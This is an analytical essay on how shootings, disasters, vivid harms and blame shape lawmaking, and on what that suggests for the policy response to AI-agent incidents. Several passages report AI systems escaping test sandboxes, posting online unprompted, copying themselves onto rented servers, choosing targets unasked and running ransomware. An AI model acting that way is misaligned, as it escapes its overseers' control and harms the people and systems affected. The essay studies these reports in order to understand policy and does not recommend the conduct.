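Shootings can lead to laws, but the data indicate that events raise the number of proposals more reliably than the number of laws. This pattern is probably not specific to guns, since one legislator can introduce a bill on any subject, while passing a law takes majorities and usually the agreement of a governor or president. The Equifax breach, for example, prompted several bills but very little new law.

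The comparison between states could also understate the effect of the best-known shootings. If a shooting is so shocking that legislators everywhere respond, the rise also occurs in the comparison states, and the method counts it as a national trend.

### The party in power

The direction of the new laws depended on who controlled the legislature. This table gives the estimated effect of a mass shooting on the following year.

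| Outcome | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more, not statistically significant |
| Gun laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more, not statistically significant |
| Laws that loosen gun restrictions | 115% more | No significant effect |
| Laws that tighten gun restrictions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Republican legislators often argue that armed citizens deter attackers, so they see a shooting as a reason to let more people carry guns. The year after a gunman attacked Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, Florida passed a law that allowed teachers to carry guns in schools. As with the Patriot Act, the shooting gave legislators a chance to pass a remedy they already favoured.

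Luca and colleagues think that parties legislate most on subjects where their own voters trust them, and that in these years Republicans had that trust on guns. Republicans' supporters were also better organised. Goss (2006) found that gun control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine, that he expects gun control advocates to have specific policies ready after future shootings, which earlier versions of the movement did not have. If he is right, the pattern of 1990 to 2014 may not last. Opponents can also resist at the fifth step, enforcement. More than 400 cities and towns have adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

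The results on loosening and tightening are weaker than those on the number of bills. Eight people who did not know the purpose of the study sorted the laws from short summaries, two to each law. The two readers agreed on only 52% of laws, and the analysis of direction uses just 37%. Shootings that killed ten or more people were an exception and led to more laws that tightened restrictions, under both parties. With only 11 cases, this is at most a hint that an extreme event may move legislators who ignore ordinary ones.

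Voters near a shooting reacted differently from Republican legislators. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that mass shootings cost Republicans 1.7 percentage points of the vote in the counties where they happened. He got similar results when he compared counties that had successful shootings with counties that had failed ones. This comparison isolates the effect of the shooting itself, since both kinds of county had someone who attempted an attack. Republican legislatures could loosen gun laws despite such losses because one county is a small part of a state, and voters elsewhere may have wanted looser laws.

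### Why relief does better than prevention

Elections may also affect what kind of measure follows a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) used presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 for almost every American county. It tested whether, after allowing for national swings, the president's party did better than usual in counties where the government had recently spent more than usual on disasters.

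Doubling spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, raised the incumbent party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

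That is a poor bargain if Healy and Malhotra are right that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage in the long run. They base this on finding that 1% more preparedness spending went with roughly 0.1% less damage a few years later. The extra 1% would have cost about $2 million a year, while 0.1% of the annual damage was about $16 million. Benefits in later years bring the total to $15 per dollar. This is an average for past projects, and a much larger programme would presumably have to include less effective ones.

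Voters can see a relief cheque and know who sent it. A flood wall may not prevent a flood until after the president who paid for it has left office, and even then voters cannot see the flood that did not happen. A safety rule for AI developers would have the same problem, because voters would not see the outbreaks it prevented.

Relief may appear to win more votes than it does if governments send it to places where they expect to gain votes anyway. Presidents have some control over where relief goes, and Healy and Malhotra cite an estimate that politics, not need, motivated nearly half of federal disaster payments. Researchers also disagree about how voters respond to disasters, with some finding that voters punish the president for the damage itself.

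Newer evidence suggests that voters are less short-sighted. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes a survey of 3,000 Americans in 2021, with a follow-up in 2023, in which 69% preferred spending on prevention and 20% preferred relief. This does not necessarily conflict with the election results, because people may favour prevention when asked to choose but not know on election day whether their government has paid for any. If so, politicians who publicised their prevention work might get more credit than those in the earlier study.

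### Applying these results to a first outbreak

Mass shootings and floods happen every year, so officials know what harm they do, and most decided long ago what they think should be done. Another shooting can draw attention to guns without giving legislators new information. Legislators would learn from a first self-sustaining outbreak of AI agents that such an outbreak is possible, which many of them may not have believed. It could therefore change minds more than these studies suggest. But its harm could also be so unfamiliar that legislators would not know how to interpret it.

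The studies also measure severity in ways that suit disasters better than software incidents. Luca and colleagues include a shooting only if at least four people died. The database behind the relief study requires ten deaths, a hundred people affected, a state of emergency or a call for international help. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would not have met either threshold. The estimated effect of one more death is therefore of little use for predicting the response to an outbreak that kills nobody but gets into thousands of computers.

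Party control should still matter, but its effect is harder to predict for AI than for guns. The two parties wanted opposite things on guns, but they are less clearly divided on AI, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. An outbreak would not necessarily lead to stricter rules for developers, just as shootings do not necessarily lead to gun control. A majority that distrusts regulation might instead fund defensive AI, or relax limits on it so that defenders can keep up. That would resemble arming teachers after a school shooting, although for AI it might be good policy.

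Even after an outbreak, researchers would find it hard to measure its effect on policy. The gun study could compare a state that had a shooting with states that did not, but agents that copied themselves onto rented servers around the world might leave no unaffected country for comparison. The test escapes of 2026 are more promising because there are many of them, so a researcher could list them and count how many led to a bill or a rule. But the list would depend largely on what companies chose to disclose, so it might leave out the escapes that changed nothing.

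## Experiments on victims, vivid harm, novelty and blame

A mass shooting brings named victims, shocking pictures and an obvious culprit together, so comparing states cannot show which of these influenced legislators. Experimenters can change one feature and hold the others constant, but they mostly measure what volunteers give or say within a few minutes, which is very different from a vote in Congress.

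### One named victim against a statistic

The identifiable victim effect is the claim that people respond more strongly to one named victim than to a statistic. The best-known evidence comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). People at a Pennsylvania university received five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, then a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Others had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. Readers of the statistics gave $1.17 on average, and readers of Rokia's story gave $2.83.

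The effect was fragile even in these experiments. Half of the participants first read a short lesson on how people give more to individuals than to statistics. In that half, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed. In another experiment, Rokia's story alone raised $2.38 and the statistics alone raised $1.14, but a letter combining them raised only $1.43. News reports about a disaster usually contain both a victim's story and a total, so they may resemble the combined letter more than Rokia's story alone.

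Small and colleagues argued that people respond emotionally to an individual but only calculate when they consider a crowd. Their data only partly support this. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, but feelings and donations were more closely related among those who read about her without the lesson.

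A photograph and a life story also give the donor more information, so Rokia's letter doesn't isolate the effect of identification. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had addressed this problem in an earlier experiment that asked people to help Habitat for Humanity build a house for a poor family. Some heard that the charity had already selected the family and others that it would select one later, but nobody learned which family it was. People gave more when they heard that the charity had already selected the family.

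Later evidence points to a much smaller effect. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 estimates from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In an experiment like the one with Rokia, where the standard deviation of donations was about $2, that correlation would mean a difference of about 20 cents, compared with the original $1.66. The three largest studies in the collection found almost no effect. The effect was reliable mainly in studies with a single victim, or with features such as a photograph of a poor child, a victim who bore little responsibility for the need, or a request for money.

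Maier and colleagues reanalysed those studies and found signs that successful experiments were more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones. After they corrected for this, the average correlation fell to 0.002. They also repeated the Rokia experiment and did not find the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public register of replications, reports that identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation, with an upper limit of 0.3%. Another team repeated a related experiment in which 1,835 Americans imagined having $5 to give towards a sick child's treatment. Names and photographs made no detectable difference.

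Some evidence supports a related claim, that people offer less help as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?* combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found this pattern. But the experiment with 1,835 Americans also compared one sick child with eight and found no difference.

A photograph of one poor child may still raise more money than a page of figures in some appeals, but the general effect is tiny or absent. The conditions that favour it would also be rare in an outbreak of AI agents, because many of the victims would be companies, and people might blame them for leaving their servers badly protected.

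Giving money also differs from supporting a law, because a donor helps one person now, while a law sets a rule for people who haven't been identified yet. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* cites a 1990 study by Redelmeier and Tversky in which doctors recommended more attentive care, such as extra low-cost tests, when they considered one patient than when they made policy for patients in general. Legislators also make policy for people in general, so even a strong effect on donations might not carry over to them.

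Advocates act as if names matter. Americans know the 1996 federal law on notifying communities about sex offenders as Megan's Law, after a murdered seven-year-old. But Megan's parents campaigned for it, so we can't separate the effect of her name from the effect of their work. The families of the 737 MAX victims also lobbied Congress in person. Organised campaigning by victims and their families may matter a great deal, but experiments with charity letters don't test its effect.

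### Why vivid harm does better in history than in the laboratory

Among the accidents compared earlier, damage that people could picture was the best predictor of a substantial new law. Experiments provide weaker evidence that vividness matters. When the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research in 1982, they found that vivid messages were usually no more persuasive than dull ones with the same content.

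The two kinds of evidence may be compatible. Participants in a laboratory read the message because the experimenter has asked them to, but outside the laboratory a message first has to compete for attention. Eisensee and Strömberg found that television covers earthquakes far more often than famines. Vivid harm could therefore affect policy mainly by getting an event into the news, even if it does little to persuade people who are already reading about it.

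Two newer experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026), one about science funding and one about satellites, tried to make risks feel personal. The researchers randomly assigned people to a personalised scenario created with AI, a vignette by an expert, or an unrelated interactive task, aiming for 300 people in each group. The personalised scenarios made distant policy risks feel closer. This is useful for campaigners, but people who feel closer to a risk may still not want a new law.

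A similar gap appears in public debate about AI. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a widely reported one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that such warnings increased public interest in regulating AI, and argues that campaigners should talk about concrete harms instead. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites studies in which support for regulation tended to rise when people learned of specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination by automated systems.

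Data centres are the most visible part of the AI industry. In a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. The result fits the idea that people react to what they can see nearby, although their objections probably have more to do with electricity bills than with rogue agents.

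An outbreak confined to rented computers would give journalists little to film. If the same software closed a hospital's emergency department, they could film ambulances, even if the technical failure was no more serious.

### Dread, novelty and signal value

Some accidents alarm people far more than their death tolls would suggest. The psychologist Paul Slovic offered an explanation in *Perception of Risk* (1987), which summarised years of surveys about hazards. In one survey, people rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, including how new each was and whether those exposed could control it. Slovic and his colleagues found two main groups of characteristics that tended to go together.

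He called the first "dread risk". Hazards score high on it if they seem uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and impose their risks on people who don't share the benefits. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest. The second was "unknown risk", which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, or slow to show their effects. Many chemical technologies scored high on it.

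These ratings help to explain why the public and experts disagree. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' judgments followed estimates of annual deaths quite closely, whereas other people's judgments depended more on dread.

Slovic used the term "signal value" for what an event suggests about worse harm to come. In his example, a train wreck may kill many people but cause little wider disturbance, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous consequences if people see it as the first of many, as happened with Three Mile Island.

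Reacting this way can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a railway has had 200 serious accidents in 100 years, or two a year. If there are three next year, the long-run average rises from 2.00 to about 2.01. Now suppose that engineers expect one serious accident a century from a new machine, but that their estimate deserves only as much weight as ten years of experience. That is equivalent to having seen 0.1 accidents in ten years. If an accident happens in the following year, the new estimate is:

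(0.1 + 1) / (10 + 1) = 0.1 accidents a year

The expected rate of accidents has risen tenfold, from one a century to one a decade, and the number of deaths played no part in the calculation. A single accident should change people's minds more when they have less experience of the technology.

A first self-sustaining population of AI agents would probably score high on both of Slovic's dimensions, because it would be new, invisible to most people and by definition beyond its operator's control. A tenth test escape would have much less signal value, because people would already know that test escapes happen. A developer could reduce the signal value of an outbreak by showing convincingly that it was caused by an unusual mistake that could not recur elsewhere.

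Slovic reported that dread was the better guide to policy preferences. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated. This may help explain why novelty had no consistent effect in the accidents compared earlier, since something can be strange without being frightening. The public may treat a new kind of software fault as a curiosity unless someone explains what it could lead to.

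The surveys are weaker evidence than the neat map of hazards suggests. Researchers usually averaged many people's ratings before looking for patterns, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals. When the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg analysed individual answers, the same characteristics explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk. The surveys also measure associations at one moment, so they cannot show that an accident changes what people want from government.

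*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that those who saw AI as a high risk, and those who knew more about it, were more likely to support regulating it. Political ideology made no significant difference, which suggests that fixed party positions would not shape the public's reaction to an outbreak as they shape American reactions to shootings. But people who already favour regulation may also be readier to call AI risky, so we cannot infer from the survey how many people would change their minds after an incident.

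### The same outbreak as four different stories

What people want government to do depends on what they think caused the harm, as well as on their fear. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people treat a bad condition as a political problem only once they attribute it to human action rather than bad luck. She called such explanations "causal stories", and they determine who can be blamed and what remedy seems fitting.

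Stone sorted them into four types by asking whether somebody acted purposefully or the action was unguided, and whether anybody intended the result. The last two columns of the table apply her scheme to an outbreak of AI agents, which she did not discuss.

| Type of cause | Stone's examples | The outbreak told this way | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: unguided action, unintended result | Earthquakes, "machines that run amok" | The agents did something nobody could have foreseen | Help for victims, more research |
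| Inadvertence: purposeful action, unintended result | Carelessness, neglect, unforeseen side effects | The developer tested powerful agents without isolating them properly | Testing rules, liability for negligence |
| Intent: purposeful action, intended result | Assault, conspiracies that work | Somebody released the agents to do damage | Prosecution |
| Mechanical cause: unguided action, intended result | People or machines that carry out someone else's will | Criminals gave the orders and the agents followed them | Pursuit of those who gave the orders, limits on access |

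Stone therefore classed runaway machines as accidents, and a company whose agents escaped would have good reason to call the escape an accident. But when agents escape during a test, people chose the model, the task and the safeguards. If those people could have isolated the agents and didn't, the cause is inadvertence. Google, Meta and Anthropic attributed their 2026 incidents to misconfigured test environments, which is also inadvertence, in the form of mild carelessness.

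The agents' behavior after they escaped may have surprised everyone, even if the escape itself was easy to prevent. Reformers will focus on the escape, while the developer will focus on how surprising the later behavior was.

Stone expected people accused of causing harm to say first that it was an accident, and to claim inadvertence if that failed. They can also argue that the system was too complicated for anyone to control. In an outbreak, one firm might have trained the model, another written the harness and a third rented out the servers. Giving each of them a small share of the responsibility may be accurate, but it leaves legislators without an obvious target.

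In her scheme, only people have purposes. But an AI agent given a broad goal chooses its own steps, so some people may see the agent itself as the culprit. Blaming the agent would partly excuse the developer, as calling the event an accident would, but it would probably frighten people more. It could also lead to different demands, such as a ban on agents above a certain capability instead of a penalty for one company.

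### Who people blame when an AI system does harm

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested whether people blame the AI. In five experiments, British and American volunteers read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts. They then rated each party from 0 to 100, and the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

The second experiment varied how much the AI system decided for itself. This table gives the average ratings.

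| What the story said | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User told the AI to make money; AI chose to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the user most when the user had ordered the crime, and the AI system most when it had chosen the crime. Their answers changed little if the system had also chosen the goal. AI safety researchers worry much more about an agent that seeks power on its own than about one that picks a bad way of following an instruction, but these participants rated the two almost alike.

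Another experiment swapped the roles and had an AI system order a human to hack. People blamed the human who carried out the order more (a rating of 87) than they blamed an AI system that carried out the same order from a human (47), evidently because they expect a person to refuse.

The fourth experiment introduced the developer. In one version, the developer's safety tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer to be an important cause in both versions, with little difference between them. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, significantly so when the AI system had chosen to hack. It left the ratings of the AI system largely unchanged, so people who blame an AI system can still blame the company that made it.

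Describing an AI system in technical detail may shield some of the people involved from blame. In their fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. The user's average blame fell from 50 to 28 when the system had chosen to hack. No developer appeared in that story, so it is still unclear whether a company could reduce its own blame by describing its product in parts.

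Courts cannot fine an AI system, so someone else must bear any blame that people assign to it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who that would be. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, which included a fake kidnapping and a loss of business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the user and the system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

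In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. How they redistributed it varied. Three jurors gave identical first answers in a case about a leaked manuscript, but made these changes:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
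| Third juror, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all of the AI system's fault to the company. The second divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. A victim with a larger share of the fault usually gets less compensation, and in a few states gets none.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 73% moved some of its fault to the victim or the user, which is too much if the company ought to take over all of it. If the fault should instead be divided in proportion to the other parties' existing shares, 27% gave the victim or the user too much. Nguyen and colleagues do not insist on either standard, but under both, the company sometimes benefited from the public's willingness to blame a machine.

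Unlike real jurors, the online volunteers decided alone and without hearing from lawyers. Their cases also involved a separate user, whereas if an agent escapes during a test, one company may be the developer, deployer and user, which leaves the victim as the only other party to blame. If the agent spread through servers whose owners had neglected security updates, the developer could point to that neglect, and the volunteers' answers suggest that some people would take the argument seriously.

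Legislators can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who pays. New EU rules make producers liable for harm from defective AI products, even without proof of negligence. They apply to products released from 9 December 2026. No US state has a similar rule for AI.

### What happens to opinion after people read about AI dangers

The most direct test of these features would be to show people a realistic incident involving AI agents, vary one feature at a time, and measure support for regulation. No such experiment appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but it concerned AI's economic effects and why the subject has not become strongly polarising.

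Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They asked Americans about AI before and after they read articles about it, and kept the 815 who passed a comprehension test. Most read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, half of them edited to describe the systems in human terms, such as "think", and half to avoid such terms. A separate group of 97 read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI.

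The warnings had a substantial effect on people's views, while the human-like wording had little or none. This should give some reassurance to critics who fear that calling agents "rogue" will mislead the public. However, the edited articles were neutral explainers that did not use that word about an attack, and repeated exposure over months could have a larger effect than one reading session.

The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society, but not regulation. The warnings were general arguments about the future and didn't describe a particular incident, victim or company. People answered right after reading them, when any effect is likely to be strongest.

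Researchers could fill this gap fairly cheaply by writing an account of one outbreak and varying whether it names a victim, whether the damage is visible, whether the developer was careless, and whether anything like it has happened before. Two versions of each feature make 16 accounts. Each participant would read one and then choose between specific measures, such as compulsory safety tests or compensation for victims, with the cost of each stated. A second survey a month later would show how much of the effect had lasted. Some participants should also read the developer's explanation, since anyone who heard about a real outbreak would hear that too.

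## AI incidents before July 2026 that did and did not lead to law

No published experiment has compared different accounts of one AI incident, but the real incidents of 2023 to mid-2026 allow a rougher comparison. American legislators passed several laws in response to incidents in which young people whose names became public came to harm. Teenagers died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, and schoolgirls discovered that classmates had used AI to make sexual images of them. Before the Hugging Face attack, legislators had done almost nothing about incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems or did most of the work for people who did, and hardly anyone could name a victim of these break-ins.

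### The chatbot deaths and California's laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after an extended relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In January 2025 two California state senators introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, which can keep up a personal relationship with a user.

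Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. According to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, SB 243 got more public attention after his death and after a leak of Meta documents about "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children. His death thus helped a bill that was already before the legislature, much as thalidomide helped Kefauver's.

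Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. According to CalMatters (2025), it requires chatbot companies to monitor chats for signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to help, remind users that the replies are artificial, and take "reasonable measures" to keep sexual material from children. On the same day he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. ArcaMax describes it as barring companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that the restrictions were too broad.

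Eleven months later, Newsom signed a much more demanding law, SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law. Maria Raine brought a photograph of her son to the event, and OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the law replaces SB 243's duties toward minors. Companies must check users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. They must also assess risks before releasing a chatbot and limit children to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting. Independent auditors will check compliance, and families can sue over some violations.

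Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of these duties start on 1 July 2027 and the first audits are not due until 2029. Until January, SB 243 applies as Newsom signed it.

### What Washington did about chatbots

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under a power that lets the agency conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025). The inquiry put chatbots on a federal agency's agenda but did not change any rules.

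The FTC's report was still forthcoming nine months later. In June 2026 the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the report could give legislators empirical evidence for debates that centre on anecdotes and high-profile incidents. This inquiry is separate from the FTC's broader investigation of AI companies, which became public on 30 September 2026. A person familiar with that investigation said it would probably look at harm to consumers from rogue AI systems, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

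Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks and criminally penalize companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. Raine's parents and Garcia had already testified to a Senate committee, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) reports that the Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched. Two House members introduced a companion bill the same day.

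The GUARD Act had not become law when the Senate left for its election recess in early October. Congress had also not agreed on broader legislation for children's online safety. The House had passed a package in June by 266 votes to 117, but the main Senate sponsors refused to support any version without a "duty of care", a general obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps against certain harms. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Senator Rand Paul then blocked the Senate's version because he thought a duty of care would make platforms remove lawful speech.

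### AI-made sexual images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to turn photographs of her and her friends into nude images and shared them on Snapchat. Girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, discovered that boys there had done something similar. One of them, Francesca Mani, also 14, began campaigning with her mother for new laws. Berry's mother spent months trying to get the images taken down, and Snapchat removed them only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

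Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The House passed it in April 2025 by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal provisions applied immediately. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, which the FTC enforces.

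The NO FAKES Act, a broader bill that would give everyone a property right in their own voice and likeness, has moved more slowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it by voice vote in June 2026. Actors, TikTok and YouTube supported it, while the industry group NetChoice opposed it. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that several senators worried about free speech, even though the bill exempts parody, news and documentaries.

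### Four intrusions that changed no law

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state hacking group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The announcement made front pages and then faded within weeks, according to Digital Spirits' August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot*. The largest response from Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

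Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. The essay says around 75% of the work was automated. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records and took control of the systems that run one state's computing. In May, the security firm Dragos reported that Claude had also identified a water utility's control systems as a target, although the attacker had not set out to find them. Digital Spirits calls the breach "wildly under-reported".

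In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and posted on public web pages without being instructed to. The disclosure was in a 244-page system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. Digital Spirits counts this among incidents that drew little or no reaction from the media or policymakers.

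The security firm Sysdig then reported a ransomware attack from late June 2026, in which an AI agent broke into a company's systems, encrypted data and left a ransom demand. Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer and called the attack the first of its kind. A person had still chosen the victim and set up the operation (CyberScoop, *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*). Expel, another security firm, thought the operator looked unskilled, since the agent had kept no keys for restoring the data and given no address for payment (*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, 2026). Most of the coverage was in the specialist press.

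The table compares US responses to AI incidents before the Hugging Face attack, using the steps on the ladder from attention to enforcement.

| Incident | Who made it public | Furthest response | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of Setzer and Raine | Parents, through lawsuits | SB 243 in California; GUARD Act through a Senate committee | 4 in California, 3 in Congress |
| Sexual images of schoolgirls | The girls and their mothers | TAKE IT DOWN Act | 4 |
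| GTG-1002 | Anthropic, prominently | One shared hearing | 2 |
| Mexican agencies | Security firms | Little coverage | 1 |
| Mythos escape | Anthropic, in a long document | Little coverage | 1 |
| JadePuffer | Sysdig | Specialist coverage | 1 |

Time explains part of the difference. Nineteen months passed between the discovery of the images in Texas and the signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whereas GTG-1002 had been public for only eight months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Eight months after the Texas images were discovered, Cruz was just introducing his bill, so the first group was ahead at that point by a bill rather than a statute. JadePuffer came barely ten days before the Hugging Face attack began, too late to conclude that Congress had ignored it. The Mexican breach also happened abroad, which gave American legislators less reason to act.

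### Victims, and parents who campaign

Experiments find at most a tiny effect from naming a victim, and a case in Colorado shows that a named victim does not guarantee a law. This evidence weakens the most obvious explanation for the difference, which is that the first group had victims people could name.

Cynthia Montoya's 13-year-old daughter, Juliana, died by suicide in November 2023, before either Setzer or Raine. Police found from her phone that chatbots had drawn her into sexual conversations. Montoya asked Colorado legislators for a law, and one of the sponsors told her she would have a say in it. According to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), his office then stopped communicating with her for weeks, and the bill appeared without her input. An anonymous source told NPR that Google had worked on the bill with a health nonprofit.

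The final Colorado law exempts twelve categories of chatbot, including those in search engines. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, thinks ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini could all claim an exemption. The sponsor replied that ordinary commercial uses of AI needed protection. The case had a named child and a mother who campaigned, but the mother still considered the law full of loopholes.

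The actions a bereaved family can take matter more than sympathy for a named victim. The family can sue, and NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over harm from chatbots. It can also show a court the chat logs of what the product wrote to the child, which makes it much harder for the company to call the harm an unforeseeable accident. And parents can attend hearings for years, long after the public has lost interest.

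The victims of intrusions rarely do any of this. Sysdig did not name the company that JadePuffer attacked. The Mexican files included records of domestic violence victims, who could endanger themselves by going public. A legislator who never meets such people may wrongly conclude that nobody was hurt.

### Model bills, simple remedies and cost

Child-protection groups were organised before the deaths, and they had bills ready. The children's technology campaign group Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064 and called it "a model", but Newsom vetoed it. By then the group had withdrawn its support from SB 243 because it thought the bill's exemptions favoured industry. Yet SB 243 became the model for other states. NPR's interviewees said that chatbot bills in at least ten states used similar language in 2026, and that several contained possible loopholes for the largest companies. Legislators may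 therefore not copy the bill backed by the group that campaigns hardest.

Hawley and Blumenthal also had a bill somewhat relevant to the intrusions, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they had introduced a month before their GUARD Act. But testing advanced models for loss of control would not obviously stop a foreign intelligence service from misusing a commercial product, and a bill has to fit the incident well enough for its sponsors to say that it would have helped.

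A law is easier to pass when the remedy is simple. A rule that platforms must remove a fake nude within 48 hours is easy to understand. The law also filled a gap, because many existing laws on intimate images did not clearly cover fakes. Hacking was already a crime, so after GTG-1002 legislators would have had to design something less familiar, such as a duty on developers to monitor their customers for misuse, and decide how much privacy those customers should give up.

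The bills in the first group also differed in scope. The narrow TAKE IT DOWN Act passed almost unanimously. The broader NO FAKES Act and the duty of care for platforms drew free-speech objections, and The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups also found the GUARD Act's wording too broad. The victims in the debates over the stalled child-safety bills were just as young and sympathetic, so sympathy for them can't explain why only the narrow bill became law.

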